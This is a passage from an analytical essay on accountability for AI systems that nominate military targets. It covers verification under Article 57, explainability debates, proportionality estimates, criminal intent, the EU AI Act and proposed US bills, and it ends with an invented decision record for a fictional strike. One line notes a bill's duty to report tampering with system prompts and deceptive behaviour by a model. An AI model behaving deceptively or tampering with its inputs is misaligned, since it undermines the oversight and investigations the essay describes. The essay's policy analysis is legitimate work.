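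Kwik and Van Engers argue that commanders need a reasonable understanding, based on earlier tests, of how a weapon will behave in the situation at hand. They do not ask commanders to obtain an explanation during an attack, which would take technical expertise or an expert on the spot and which they think would probably be neither reasonable nor efficient. But they are writing mainly about physical weapons. A commander who launches a weapon has to predict its behaviour, whereas an officer who receives a target nomination already has the output and has to decide whether to believe it. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, note that decision-support systems have received comparatively little attention in the debate.

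Sullivan also infers too quickly that verifying a target requires the software's reasons for nominating it. Article 57 requires the commander to verify that building 137 is a military objective, not that the software had good grounds for naming it. According to the model card, the nomination has a 78% chance of being correct. If patrols report weapons at 60% of real depots and only 3% of other buildings, a patrol's report of weapons there raises that chance to about 99%, even if nobody knows how the network works.

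But this calculation works only if the report is independent of the nomination. If the second source is an analyst who read the same four-year-old database entry, the chance stays at 78%. The dozens of people who reviewed the Minab target probably relied on the same source. A commander therefore has to know which sources the system used to find a different one.

The duty to verify thus leads to a weaker requirement than Sullivan's. When there is independent evidence, the commander needs a list of the sources behind this nomination, with their dates, but does not need to know how much each source raised the score.

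Sullivan's argument is much stronger when there is no independent evidence, as must often happen in enemy territory, because the nomination is then the only reason to treat the building as a target. Knowing how much each source counted also saves time. If one of the system's 40 documents determined the result, the officer should check that one first.

### Missile seekers and Wood's dog

In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, opposes a general requirement that military AI explain its outputs. He argues that a weapon's users need to be able to predict what it will do. Anti-radiation missiles find radars by their signals, and ships' close-in guns identify incoming threats mainly by speed and heading. Armed forces have used both for decades without asking for an explanation of each engagement. Soldiers learn in training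 when such weapons work and when they don't. And if no human is watching a weapon during its mission, no one can read an explanation at the time.

The obvious reply is that a missile's seeker pursues a target someone has already chosen, while a nomination gives a reason for choosing one. Wood's examples blur this distinction somewhat, because some anti-radiation missiles select a target from the radars they detect. Even so, the commander knows the criterion in advance. The missile will attack something that transmits like an enemy radar, and such a transmission is good evidence that the source is one. A network that nominates buildings may use a criterion that nobody knows, so nobody can judge whether it is sensible.

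Reliability is also harder to establish for nominations than for missiles. A missile test ends in a hit or a miss, but after a strike on a building, the evidence may be under the rubble and the army may never learn whether there were weapons inside. If it never finds out which nominations were wrong, it cannot know whether the 90% precision from the test still holds.

Wood compares AI systems to military dogs. A dog's mind is opaque, but its handler learns to predict what it will do, and it seems fair to hold the handler responsible for mistakes. Wood says his own dog, Buddy, sniffs in six ways, including one when Buddy suspects there is food and another when he knows there is. Wood can tell them apart at once, but explaining them to a stranger would not help the stranger much. An animal psychologist might understand dogs better in general and still predict Buddy less well. Wood therefore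 wants armies to give AI systems dedicated handlers who train with them from the start.

This is good advice for a weapon that a unit uses every day. Wood understands Buddy's sniffing because he sees what Buddy finds, but an officer who approves nominations from a desk seldom sees what was in the building. The supplier may also replace the model with a new version, and experience with the old one may not apply to it.

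Wood also has practical objections to explanations. He repeats an example from Cynthia Rudin, a critic of post-hoc explanations, in which two heat maps of the same photograph look almost identical, although one shows the evidence for a husky and the other for a flute. He argues that short explanations can mislead and that soldiers lack time for long ones. He fears that armies will treat explainability as a formality and give the system to people who barely know it. He points out that USS Vincennes shot down an airliner because its crew and combat system worked badly together, not because the system was opaque, and the official investigation supports him.

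The experiments on heat maps and overreliance support much of this argument, but a dated list of sources avoids most of these problems because an officer can check it without trusting any account of the network's computation. Wood accepts that explanations help designers and engineers who investigate a mistake, so he would not object to an investigator wanting one. He also assumes that armies act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false alarms, even if that means missing real targets. His case is weaker for an army that lowers the threshold to get more targets.

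### People also misreport their reasons

Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, questions whether human decisions were ever as explainable as critics of AI assume. In one experiment, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a detergent, but they attributed their choice to the box or to what their mothers bought. In another, people chose the more attractive of two women from photographs, and the experimenter sometimes secretly gave them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed only 25% of the swaps. Those who missed a swap readily explained why they had preferred the woman they had not chosen.

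Molly Kovite's military example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in September 1983 that a warning of an American nuclear attack was false. He gave sensible reasons: the system showed only five missiles, it was new, the alarm had passed its checks suspiciously quickly, and ground radars detected nothing. He also mentioned a funny feeling in his gut, which Kovite thinks probably decided the matter. She suggests that AI built to explain itself could give commanders more accurate answers than soldiers do.

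If the law accepts soldiers who misreport their reasons, it may seem unfair to demand more of software. One reply is that people, unlike neural networks, can be questioned and punished. An investigator can ask an analyst whether they opened the drone footage, compare the answer with the log, and recommend charges if the analyst lied. Knowing this, the analyst may take more care. But the threat of punishment does not give people better insight into their own minds. Some of the Vincennes crew, questioned in a formal investigation, still remembered altitudes that the tapes contradicted.

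A better reply is that the law requires a decision to be reasonable on the information available, not an accurate account of what happened in someone's brain. Even if Petrov decided on instinct, others can check his reasons by finding out whether the ground radars detected missiles. Likewise, if an analyst approves an attack on building 137 because a patrol saw weapons, others can check that reason, whatever else influenced the analyst.

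Kovite's experiments therefore lower the standard for machines in one respect. People cannot perfectly explain their own thinking, so no one should demand a perfect explanation of a computation. But the explanation must still be faithful when the machine's nomination is the only evidence. If the network responded to the colour of the roof, a plausible explanation about lorries gives the commander no reason to believe that the building is a depot.

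### Proportionality and numerical estimates

Verifying a target is a question of fact, but proportionality also requires judgement, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Sullivan cites Germany's position that military advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract. He thinks that software may estimate civilian harm very well, but that the value of destroying a target changes as the war goes on.

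Taylor Woodcock distinguishes software that advises whether an attack is proportionate from software that only supplies information, in an article that the Asser Institute announced in *New Publication on Human Machine Interaction, Human Agency, and Proportionality* (2023). She considers the first kind unfit for its purpose. A model compares a new case with patterns in its training data, whereas the commander has to judge the particular attack in its own circumstances and give weight to human life. A better explanation of the model's answer would not solve this, because the commander would still have to make that judgement.

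Her argument is convincing against a commander who simply adopts the software's answer, but less so against one who decides first and then uses the software as a check. Human legal advisers also reason from earlier cases, and a warning that an attack looks unlike those the army has approved before could make a commander reconsider.

For software that supplies information, Woodcock wants commanders to have a basic understanding of how the system works, an explanation of why it produced this output, and a justification of how they used it. She does not demand a complete technical explanation. Her example is a system that estimates how many civilians are in an area. If its training data reflect a past practice of treating armed men of a certain age as fighters, the system may leave out civilians who fit that description. The attack then looks proportionate because of an error that the commander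 cannot see in the total.

The reason for an estimate also affects which precautions a commander should take. Suppose the software estimates that an attack on building 137 will kill four civilians. That could mean a family of four who live next door and are almost always at home, or a 10% chance that 40 people will be queuing at a clinic across the street. Both average four deaths. In the first case, the commander might use a smaller bomb or warn the family. In the second, someone should look at the street just before the strike. Article 57 requires all feasible precautions, but a commander who sees only the number four doesn't know which of these to take.

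American forces used numbers in this way long before machine learning. Dorsey describes "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", which set how many expected civilian deaths a commander could accept before needing a superior's approval. Reported values ranged from zero to 30, and the Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018. They were meant to determine who approved an attack, not whether it was lawful. Dorsey argues that they influenced that judgement anyway, because people anchor on the first number they see. If the limit is 30, an estimate of 12 can look small before anyone has asked what the attack would achieve. Unnamed sources described similar limits for whole categories of target in Gaza, but the IDF denies using them.

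The explanation is plausible, though commanders might have accepted the same harm without a cut-off value. Some of Dorsey's evidence on how software affects judgement comes from other fields, including a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI.

She also warns that estimation tools often omit important effects, including secondary explosions, which could be the most serious omission for building 137. If the building is a weapons depot, the ammunition may explode and kill people in the surrounding houses. If it is not, there is no military advantage to weigh against their deaths.

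*Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* argues that the problem lies partly in the law itself. Proportionality has, it argues, grown from a specific rule into a general way of seeking compromises, and it resembles AI decision support because both rely on cost-benefit analysis. The paper concludes that proportionality makes it easier for armies to present new technology as lawful. Woodcock, by contrast, argues that the same rule sets a standard that software cannot meet. Both could be right, because the rule requires a judgement that nobody can calculate, but allows a commander who has done a calculation to claim to have made that judgement.

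Dorsey recommends that armies compare the harm they expected from each attack with the harm they later find, using the same measures for both. To do this, they need a decision record that preserves the original estimate. Otherwise, an army might underestimate deaths in crowded districts for years without noticing.

### Investigation, command and state responsibility

After an attack, the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I require states to act on violations. Kwik and Van Engers divide this duty into "suppression" and "repression". Suppression covers everything a state can do to prevent violations or stop them happening again, such as investigations, new instructions and disciplinary action. Repression means prosecuting the most serious violations, called grave breaches.

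An investigator needs the decision record to establish what staff saw and did, and usually also needs the reason for the output to prevent a repetition. If a stale entry caused the nomination of building 137, correcting the entry helps every system that reads the database. If the network mistook hay wagons for military lorries, every unit with that version of the software has the same problem, and correcting the database will not help. The enemy might also have deceived the system. Kwik and Van Engers hold that an army that cannot correct the cause of a malfunction should withdraw the weapon.

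They note that investigation is especially difficult when a weapon destroys itself on impact. Decision-support software is easier to investigate because its inputs and outputs are on servers that survive the strike. But the treaties do not list the records an army must keep, so the army's own rules and domestic law determine whether anything is left to examine.

Under the rule of command responsibility in Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, commanders are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information from which they should have concluded that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible steps within their power to prevent or punish it. Software is not a subordinate in this sense, because the rules apply to people. But logs showing that analysts approved hundreds of nominations in 20 seconds each would be information about subordinates,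 as would complaints that nobody was opening the underlying intelligence. A prosecutor could use either without an explanation of any score. The rule still requires a breach by a subordinate, and there may be none if the analyst acted reasonably in trusting the system.

A state can be responsible for a strike even if no individual is found guilty. Article 91 makes a state responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces, so it cannot shift the blame to the software or its supplier. The victims' families would still have to show that the strike broke a rule. Kwik and Van Engers write that the law does not penalise people who acted rationally and in good faith on a mistaken but reasonable expectation. The families' best evidence would be a record showing that the entry was four years old and that an analyst could have checked it in minutes. The state normally holds that record and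 may classify it.

### Criminal intent when nobody understood the recommendation

The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction, so a mistake is not usually enough. Where the crime depends on a consequence, the accused must have meant to cause it or known that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An officer who sincerely believed that building 137 was a depot did not intend to attack civilians, even if that belief was careless.

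Kwik and Van Engers fear that opacity will make such defences routine, because an accused who could not see how the system worked can say that its error was unforeseeable. They consider a less demanding standard, *dolus eventualis*, which requires only that the accused knew of a risk and accepted it. A 2007 ICC ruling described this standard, but later chambers rejected it as a reading of the Rome Statute. Kwik and Van Engers think that even this standard would not be met if the user had no idea what the system might do, and that opacity could then protect users and designers by keeping them ignorant.

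Their main example comes from finance. Michael Coscia, an American trader, used software that placed orders he did not mean to fill, in order to move prices. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked for the program to work this way. If he had only told a learning system to maximise profit, and it had developed the tactic by itself, prosecutors would have found it very hard to prove intent. The same difficulty arises with a commander who tells engineers to produce more targets. But if a surviving order shows that the commander lowered the threshold after being told that many more civilian homes would be nominated, the prosecutor has evidence of the commander's state of mind and doesn't need to interpret the network.

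Unexplained errors also make causation harder to establish. If wind blows a missile into a block of flats, courts can still treat the person who fired it as the cause if a reasonable person could have foreseen the result. When nobody knows why a system misclassified a building, it is hard to say whether anyone could have foreseen the error. An enemy fighter who disguises a vehicle to escape detection could also inadvertently cause the system to flag a civilian one instead.

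Still, an accused can know a lot about a system without understanding its individual outputs. A commander might know that 10% of nominations are wrong and approve 200 strikes without further checks. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 buildings are military is less than one in a billion, so the commander is almost certain that some strikes will hit civilian buildings, but doesn't know which ones. A prosecutor could argue that this satisfies the requirement of knowledge for the campaign as a whole. The defence would answer that each attack is a separate decision, and that the commander believed each target was 90% likely to be military. No court appears to have ruled on such a case involving AI.

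If the system's explanation showed that the nomination depended on a four-year-old entry and the officer approved it anyway, the explanation would be evidence that the officer knew of the risk. That evidence may still not establish a war crime under the Rome Statute, because knowing that an entry is old is different from knowing that civilians will die. It could be enough for disciplinary action, since an army can punish an officer for failing to make a required check without proving that the officer foresaw any deaths.

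## Laws and bills that require a record of each decision

The law of armed conflict requires states to investigate suspected violations but mostly lets them decide what records to keep. Some civilian laws are more specific. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which takes effect in stages, has separate rules for documenting a system, logging its operation and explaining a decision to the person it affects. In 2026, several US senators proposed similar duties for the Pentagon.

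### Three duties in the EU AI Act

Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job candidates or scores loan applicants. Article 11 requires a company to write technical documentation before it puts such a system on the market. This documentation resembles a long model card combined with a datasheet. It includes the system's purpose and version, its main design choices, the origin of its training data, its test results and its foreseeable risks.

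Article 12 requires that the system be able to log events automatically while it is running, so that people can notice risks and monitor how it works. The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for faces in a crowd. That log must show when each use began and ended, which database the software searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. A similar log for nomination 137, the invented example of a building in a town, would identify the footage, the depot database and the officers, but would not necessarily include the score or the officers' reasons.

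Companies and users normally have to keep logs for at least six months. Military inquiries can take longer, as the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab strike has.

Article 86 lets people demand a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation relies on the output of certain high-risk systems for a decision that seriously harms their interests. The explanation must cover the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention the system's internal computation, so a bank could probably comply by naming the missed payments that led it to refuse a loan.

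The EU AI Act excludes AI that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes (Article 2(3)), but it would cover a police force's use of the same software. The preamble gives as one reason that international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. But international law has no equivalent of Article 12 or Article 86, so the family of someone killed in an air strike lacks the right to an explanation that a rejected job applicant can have under the Act.

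### What the EU court counts as a useful explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how good an explanation has to be under the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check rated her a bad risk.

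The court held that the customer was entitled to learn which of her personal data the company had used and how, including the procedure and principles it had "actually applied". A complex formula would not satisfy this right, nor would a detailed description of every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

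The ruling does not bind armies, but its standard suits them well. Giving an investigator every parameter of the network behind nomination 137 would not count as an explanation in the court's sense. A statement such as "Without the database entry, the score would have been 0.61" would come much closer. The words "actually applied" also exclude a plausible explanation that does not describe what the software did.

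### What S. 4656 requires for investigations

Of the American bills, S. 4656 distinguishes documentation from records particularly clearly. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 2 June 2026 as the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It covers autonomous weapons and software that only recommends targets. Before units could use a covered application in operations, an official no lower than an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to determine in writing that it met the requirements in section 3(c).

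One requirement is documentation of the intended missions, environments and targets, along with known limitations, failure modes and assumptions. Another is logging, auditability and record retention "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review". These are separate requirements, so the Pentagon couldn't satisfy the second with a good model card. For the system behind nomination 137, the documentation should state that depot entries go out of date, and the log should record that nobody had checked this entry for four years when the officer approved the attack.

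The bill doesn't specify what a log must contain or how long the Pentagon must keep it. The official has to judge whether the logs are sufficient before the system has nominated anything in a real operation. A good test would be a mock investigation, in which the official picks one nomination from a field exercise and asks an outsider to reconstruct it from the stored records alone.

Under Section 4, the people accountable for a system must have access to the information they need to understand the basis for its significant outputs, but only "to the extent technically feasible". The Pentagon could invoke this qualification to avoid explaining the inner workings of a neural network, but it would have a harder time using it to avoid providing a list of sources and their dates.

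A separate rule would make contractors report certain incidents within 72 hours or seven days. These include stolen model parameters, tampering with system prompts or with the databases a model searches, and deceptive behaviour by a model. An outdated entry made in good faith is not tampering, so a false nomination like number 137 would probably go unreported unless the defense secretary added such cases to the list.

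### The other Senate bills

Four other proposals differ a good deal on these points. A dash in the table means that Just Security's July comparison of the bills cites no such provision.

| Sponsors | Understanding | Records | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand | Decision-makers can see the basis for significant outputs, where feasible | Logs good enough for an investigation | Contractors report security incidents and worrying model behaviour |
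| Coons and Reed | Users have some understanding of the system | Monitoring and reporting after deployment | Part of the same monitoring and reporting |
| Schiff | Operators assess whether outputs comply with US and international law | A designated commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements | A repository of incidents and system failures |
| Kelly | Commanders and operators understand the weapon's operational context | The Pentagon keeps records relating to targeting decisions | — |
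| Slotkin | — | — | — |

Elissa Slotkin's bill consists almost entirely of prohibitions. It would allow the defense secretary to waive its ban on certain autonomous weapons if, among other conditions, their error rate was no higher than that of trained people. An error rate is an average, so it would not help anyone examine a particular strike.

Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), comes closest to requiring a decision record for every target, but its stated purpose concerns autonomous weapons. Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), defines such weapons more broadly than Gillibrand's. It covers a weapon that can identify, select "or" engage targets by itself, while Gillibrand's requires the weapon to select "and" engage them. Schiff's definition could therefore include a weapon that chooses a target but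 waits for a person to fire, though it might still exclude software that is not part of a weapon.

Just Security found that the bills give little guidance on which records the military must keep to reconstruct a decision or explain it to the civilians affected. Few require anyone to monitor civilian harm. A repository of technical failures might never include a case in which software correctly copied a wrong label and people died as a result.

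### The fiscal 2027 defense act

These bills were most likely to become law as part of the annual defense authorization act. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18–9 for its version of the act on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that that version's rules on military AI largely follow the bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed and include substantial parts of Kelly's. The committee's Republican majority accepted these rules.

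The committee's text would require systems to keep records of target selection data and "logic". For nomination 137, the data would include the footage and the database entry behind it. The meaning of "logic" is less clear. It could mean the reason the network gave the building a score of 0.83, which perhaps nobody can reliably supply. It could also mean the rule that the system nominates any building with a score of at least 0.80. A contractor would presumably prefer this second reading, because the rule takes only one line to write down.

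The text would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. According to Just Security, section 1524 would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 with rules on auditability, traceability and accountability. The update would have to cover AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about the use of force. The current directive generally doesn't cover separate decision-support software, so this would be a significant change. But the section doesn't specify what a record should contain. Another section would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

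Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate bill on 14 July, when a motion to proceed failed by 50 votes to 46. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the war with Iran and the level of spending. The House passed its bill on 22 July. MeriTalk gives the vote as 219–206, while *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) gives it as 216–212. In November, Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act and the defense budget at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

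On 28 November, Huber (2026) wrote in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* that Congress was still negotiating the final text. The fiscal year was then 58 days old. Since 1977, Congress has completed the act an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, so the delay was not extraordinary. Just Security expected the usual final votes in December or January.

At the start of December, none of the proposed record-keeping duties had become law. Both chambers wanted some form of incident reporting and some policy on accountability, so those have the best chance of surviving. Only the Senate version specifically requires records of target selection data. Negotiators could replace that requirement with a general instruction to promote traceability in the directive, and the Pentagon would then decide what to store. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field,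 2026) describes the House as friendlier to industry and the Senate as sometimes more rigid, which suggests that pressure for such a compromise might come from the House.

### Kroll's case for traceability

Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues on theoretical grounds for record-keeping in *Outlining Traceability* (2021). He holds that accountability requires people to establish how a system worked, how its developers built it and for what purpose. In his view, records of the system's construction and operation must be linked to the people who made the relevant choices, and an explanation of the mechanism alone is not enough for accountability.

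For Nomination 137, a heat map might show that the network responded to the lorries, but not who connected the outdated database, who set the threshold at 0.80, or why the officer did not look for a second source. A commander or a court can hold someone responsible for these choices, and investigators can trace them without understanding the network.

The argument is harder to apply when the record is complete but the model's reason remains unknown. Suppose the same system gives building 152 a score of 0.88, and the army destroys the building, which turns out to be a bakery. All the sources were recent and accurate, and a replay returns the same score. Investigators remove each source in turn, but the score stays above 0.80, and they can't work out why the network classified a bakery as a depot.

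They can still learn a lot from the records, which might show that the officer skipped a second check that the unit required, that the commander never enforced this rule, and that the supplier had not tested the system on buildings that receive deliveries at night. The network's opacity does not excuse anyone, and the army can discipline the officer, compensate the baker's family and suspend use of the software.

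But the investigators don't know which other nominations have the same fault. If they knew that the network mistook flour lorries for military ones, they might have to recheck only 12 of that week's 200 nominations. Without knowing the reason, they have to recheck all 200 or accept the risk. The second source may also have been wrong even though everyone followed the rules. The record would then clear the people involved, but the army couldn't learn from it what to fix.

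Kroll's position can accommodate this case because he wants traceability to help explain why a system behaves as it does. By his standard, the inquiry into building 152 is incomplete. The case supports keeping records first, because investigators need them for any later explanation, and continuing to look for the reason when the same error could kill again.

### A decision record for building 137

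The following record is invented, like the nomination it describes. The software could fill in everything except the approver's grounds automatically.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Nomination | Building 137, 14 May 2026, 02:10 |
| Source 1 | Drone footage from the nights of 11 to 13 May 2026, showing 14 lorries; copy attached |
| Source 2 | Depot database entry, created in 2017, last checked on 9 May 2022, images compared not stated; copy attached |
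| Versions | Vehicle detector 4.2, ranking model 2.7, threshold of 0.80 set by Colonel A on 2 May 2026 |
| Output and confidence | "Probable weapons depot", score 0.83; 0.61 without source 2 |
| Alternatives shown | "Commercial warehouse", score 0.35, on a second tab that the approver did not open |
| Warning | "Source 2 is more than one year old", shown at 02:14:20 and dismissed at 02:14:24 |
| Review time | 3 minutes 10 seconds; footage open for 95 seconds, source 2 never opened |
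| Approver's grounds | "Lorries at night and database listing fit a depot. No civilians seen." Captain B, 02:17 |

An investigator can learn the most important facts from the record in a few minutes. The system would not have nominated the building without the database entry. It warned Captain B about the entry's age, and the captain dismissed the warning after four seconds without opening the entry. The captain wrote down the grounds before the attack, so they are not an excuse made up afterwards. The record shows who chose the threshold, in case several officers later deny it.

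The record does not establish whether the building was a depot on 14 May, which someone has to find out from photographs, witnesses or the rubble. It also does not show why the ranking model gave the entry so much weight, although the supplier could investigate this with the stored inputs and versions.

The record also cannot show what Captain B was thinking. The captain might have ignored the warning because of what an earlier briefing had said about the building, or might have been tired. "No civilians seen" is also weak evidence that there were none, because the drone filmed at night and could have missed people who work in the building by day.

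A record like this also lacks any information that never reached the system. For the Minab school, it would have preserved the old military label but not the analyst's 2019 note, unless someone had designed the system to search the tool that held the note.

The record is more useful when it can be compared with others. If approvers dismissed the same warning in 60 of that week's 200 nominations, Captain B's behaviour was common in the unit, and the commander bears more responsibility than the captain. The captain bears more responsibility if this was the only dismissal.

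### Cost, speed, security and entries by rote

Storage is probably the smallest cost. If a large command receives 1,000 nominations a day and keeps two gigabytes of footage and documents for each, it will add 730 terabytes a year. At $20 per terabyte a month, a plausible price for ordinary commercial storage, keeping one year's records would cost about $175,000 a year. A classified system might cost ten times as much, which would still be small compared with the price of the weapons.

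The larger expenses are adapting old software, preserving each version of a model, and paying people to read the records. An army could limit these by keeping full records for nominations that led to a strike and for a random sample of the rest. It should keep records of all strikes, not only those that went wrong, because investigators need ordinary cases for comparison. Records of rejected nominations are also useful because they show whether officers ever disagree with the software.

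Commanders may object that record-keeping slows them down. Automatic logging takes none of the operator's time, but writing the grounds for each decision does. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 approvals a day would take about five and a half hours of staff time, spread over many people. That is acceptable when the targets are buildings that will still be there the next day. But a crew like the one at the Patriot battery should not have to type its grounds before defending itself. It could state them afterwards, and the record should mark them as written later.

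The security objection is stronger. An enemy who stole the records would learn which sources the army has and what its software looks for. The enemy could then hide real depots or make civilian buildings look like military ones. Much of this material is already on the army's servers, but collecting it in one place makes a theft more damaging. Encryption and separate storage for the most sensitive sources reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

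Armies also have to protect the records from tampering by their own staff. A program can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the contents of each record. If anyone later changes even one letter, the record no longer matches its hash. An inspector general could hold the hashes without holding the secret records. This would expose later changes to a record, but not a lie an officer entered at the time.

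Finally, officers may fill in the record by rote. After a week of nominations, Captain B could be pasting "fits a depot, no civilians seen" into every file. A mandatory field does not prevent this. Brandes's automatic check, for example, accepted a record whose main fields were all empty.

A more specific question, such as "Which source did you check that the system did not use?", would be harder to answer with a stock phrase, and "none" would be a useful answer. Auditors can also compare what officers write with what they opened, and question an officer who claims to have examined a database entry that the log shows as unopened. Officers who knew they were being monitored would learn to open every file for a few seconds, which would make review times less informative. The best remedy is probably to have experienced analysts redo a sample of the assessments from scratch.

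### Secrecy and who may read the record

In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, writes that secrecy already hides national security decisions from the public. AI adds a second black box because even the officials with access may not understand how a system reached its output. A decision record helps those officials, but it does not by itself inform people outside the government.

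The approving officer needs to see the record's contents before the attack. This is difficult when a source is so secret that the officer receives only a conclusion, such as "reliable reporting indicates a depot". The army could still show the officer the month and year of the report. That would rarely expose the source, and it would have been enough to raise doubts about building 137.

Investigators and the inspector general should be able to read everything, including sources the officer could not see. The supplier needs its model's inputs and outputs to look for faults, but may not need the officers' names or the intelligence behind every source.

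The Senate bills rely on Congress as their main outside check. Under Gillibrand's bill, the armed services committees would receive notice before the first operational use of each category of high-consequence AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The notice would identify the accountable decision-makers and summarise the tests, but it would not include individual decisions. A committee could ask to see 50 records a quarter, chosen at random by its own cleared staff so that the Pentagon could not select the best ones.

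Courts have some experience with secret evidence. In American criminal trials, a judge can examine classified material in private and allow the government to give the defence a summary. In civil cases, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence, which sometimes ends the case. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company that wants to withhold business secrets from a customer must give them to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The same procedure could work for an air strike if the judge had the necessary clearance, although governments would resist letting a court decide what to disclose.

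The people who lived near building 137 would not need the full record to understand what had happened. The army could tell them that it had relied on a database entry nobody had checked for four years, and that an officer had dismissed a warning about the entry's age. Neither fact would reveal what the army's drones can see or who its informants are.
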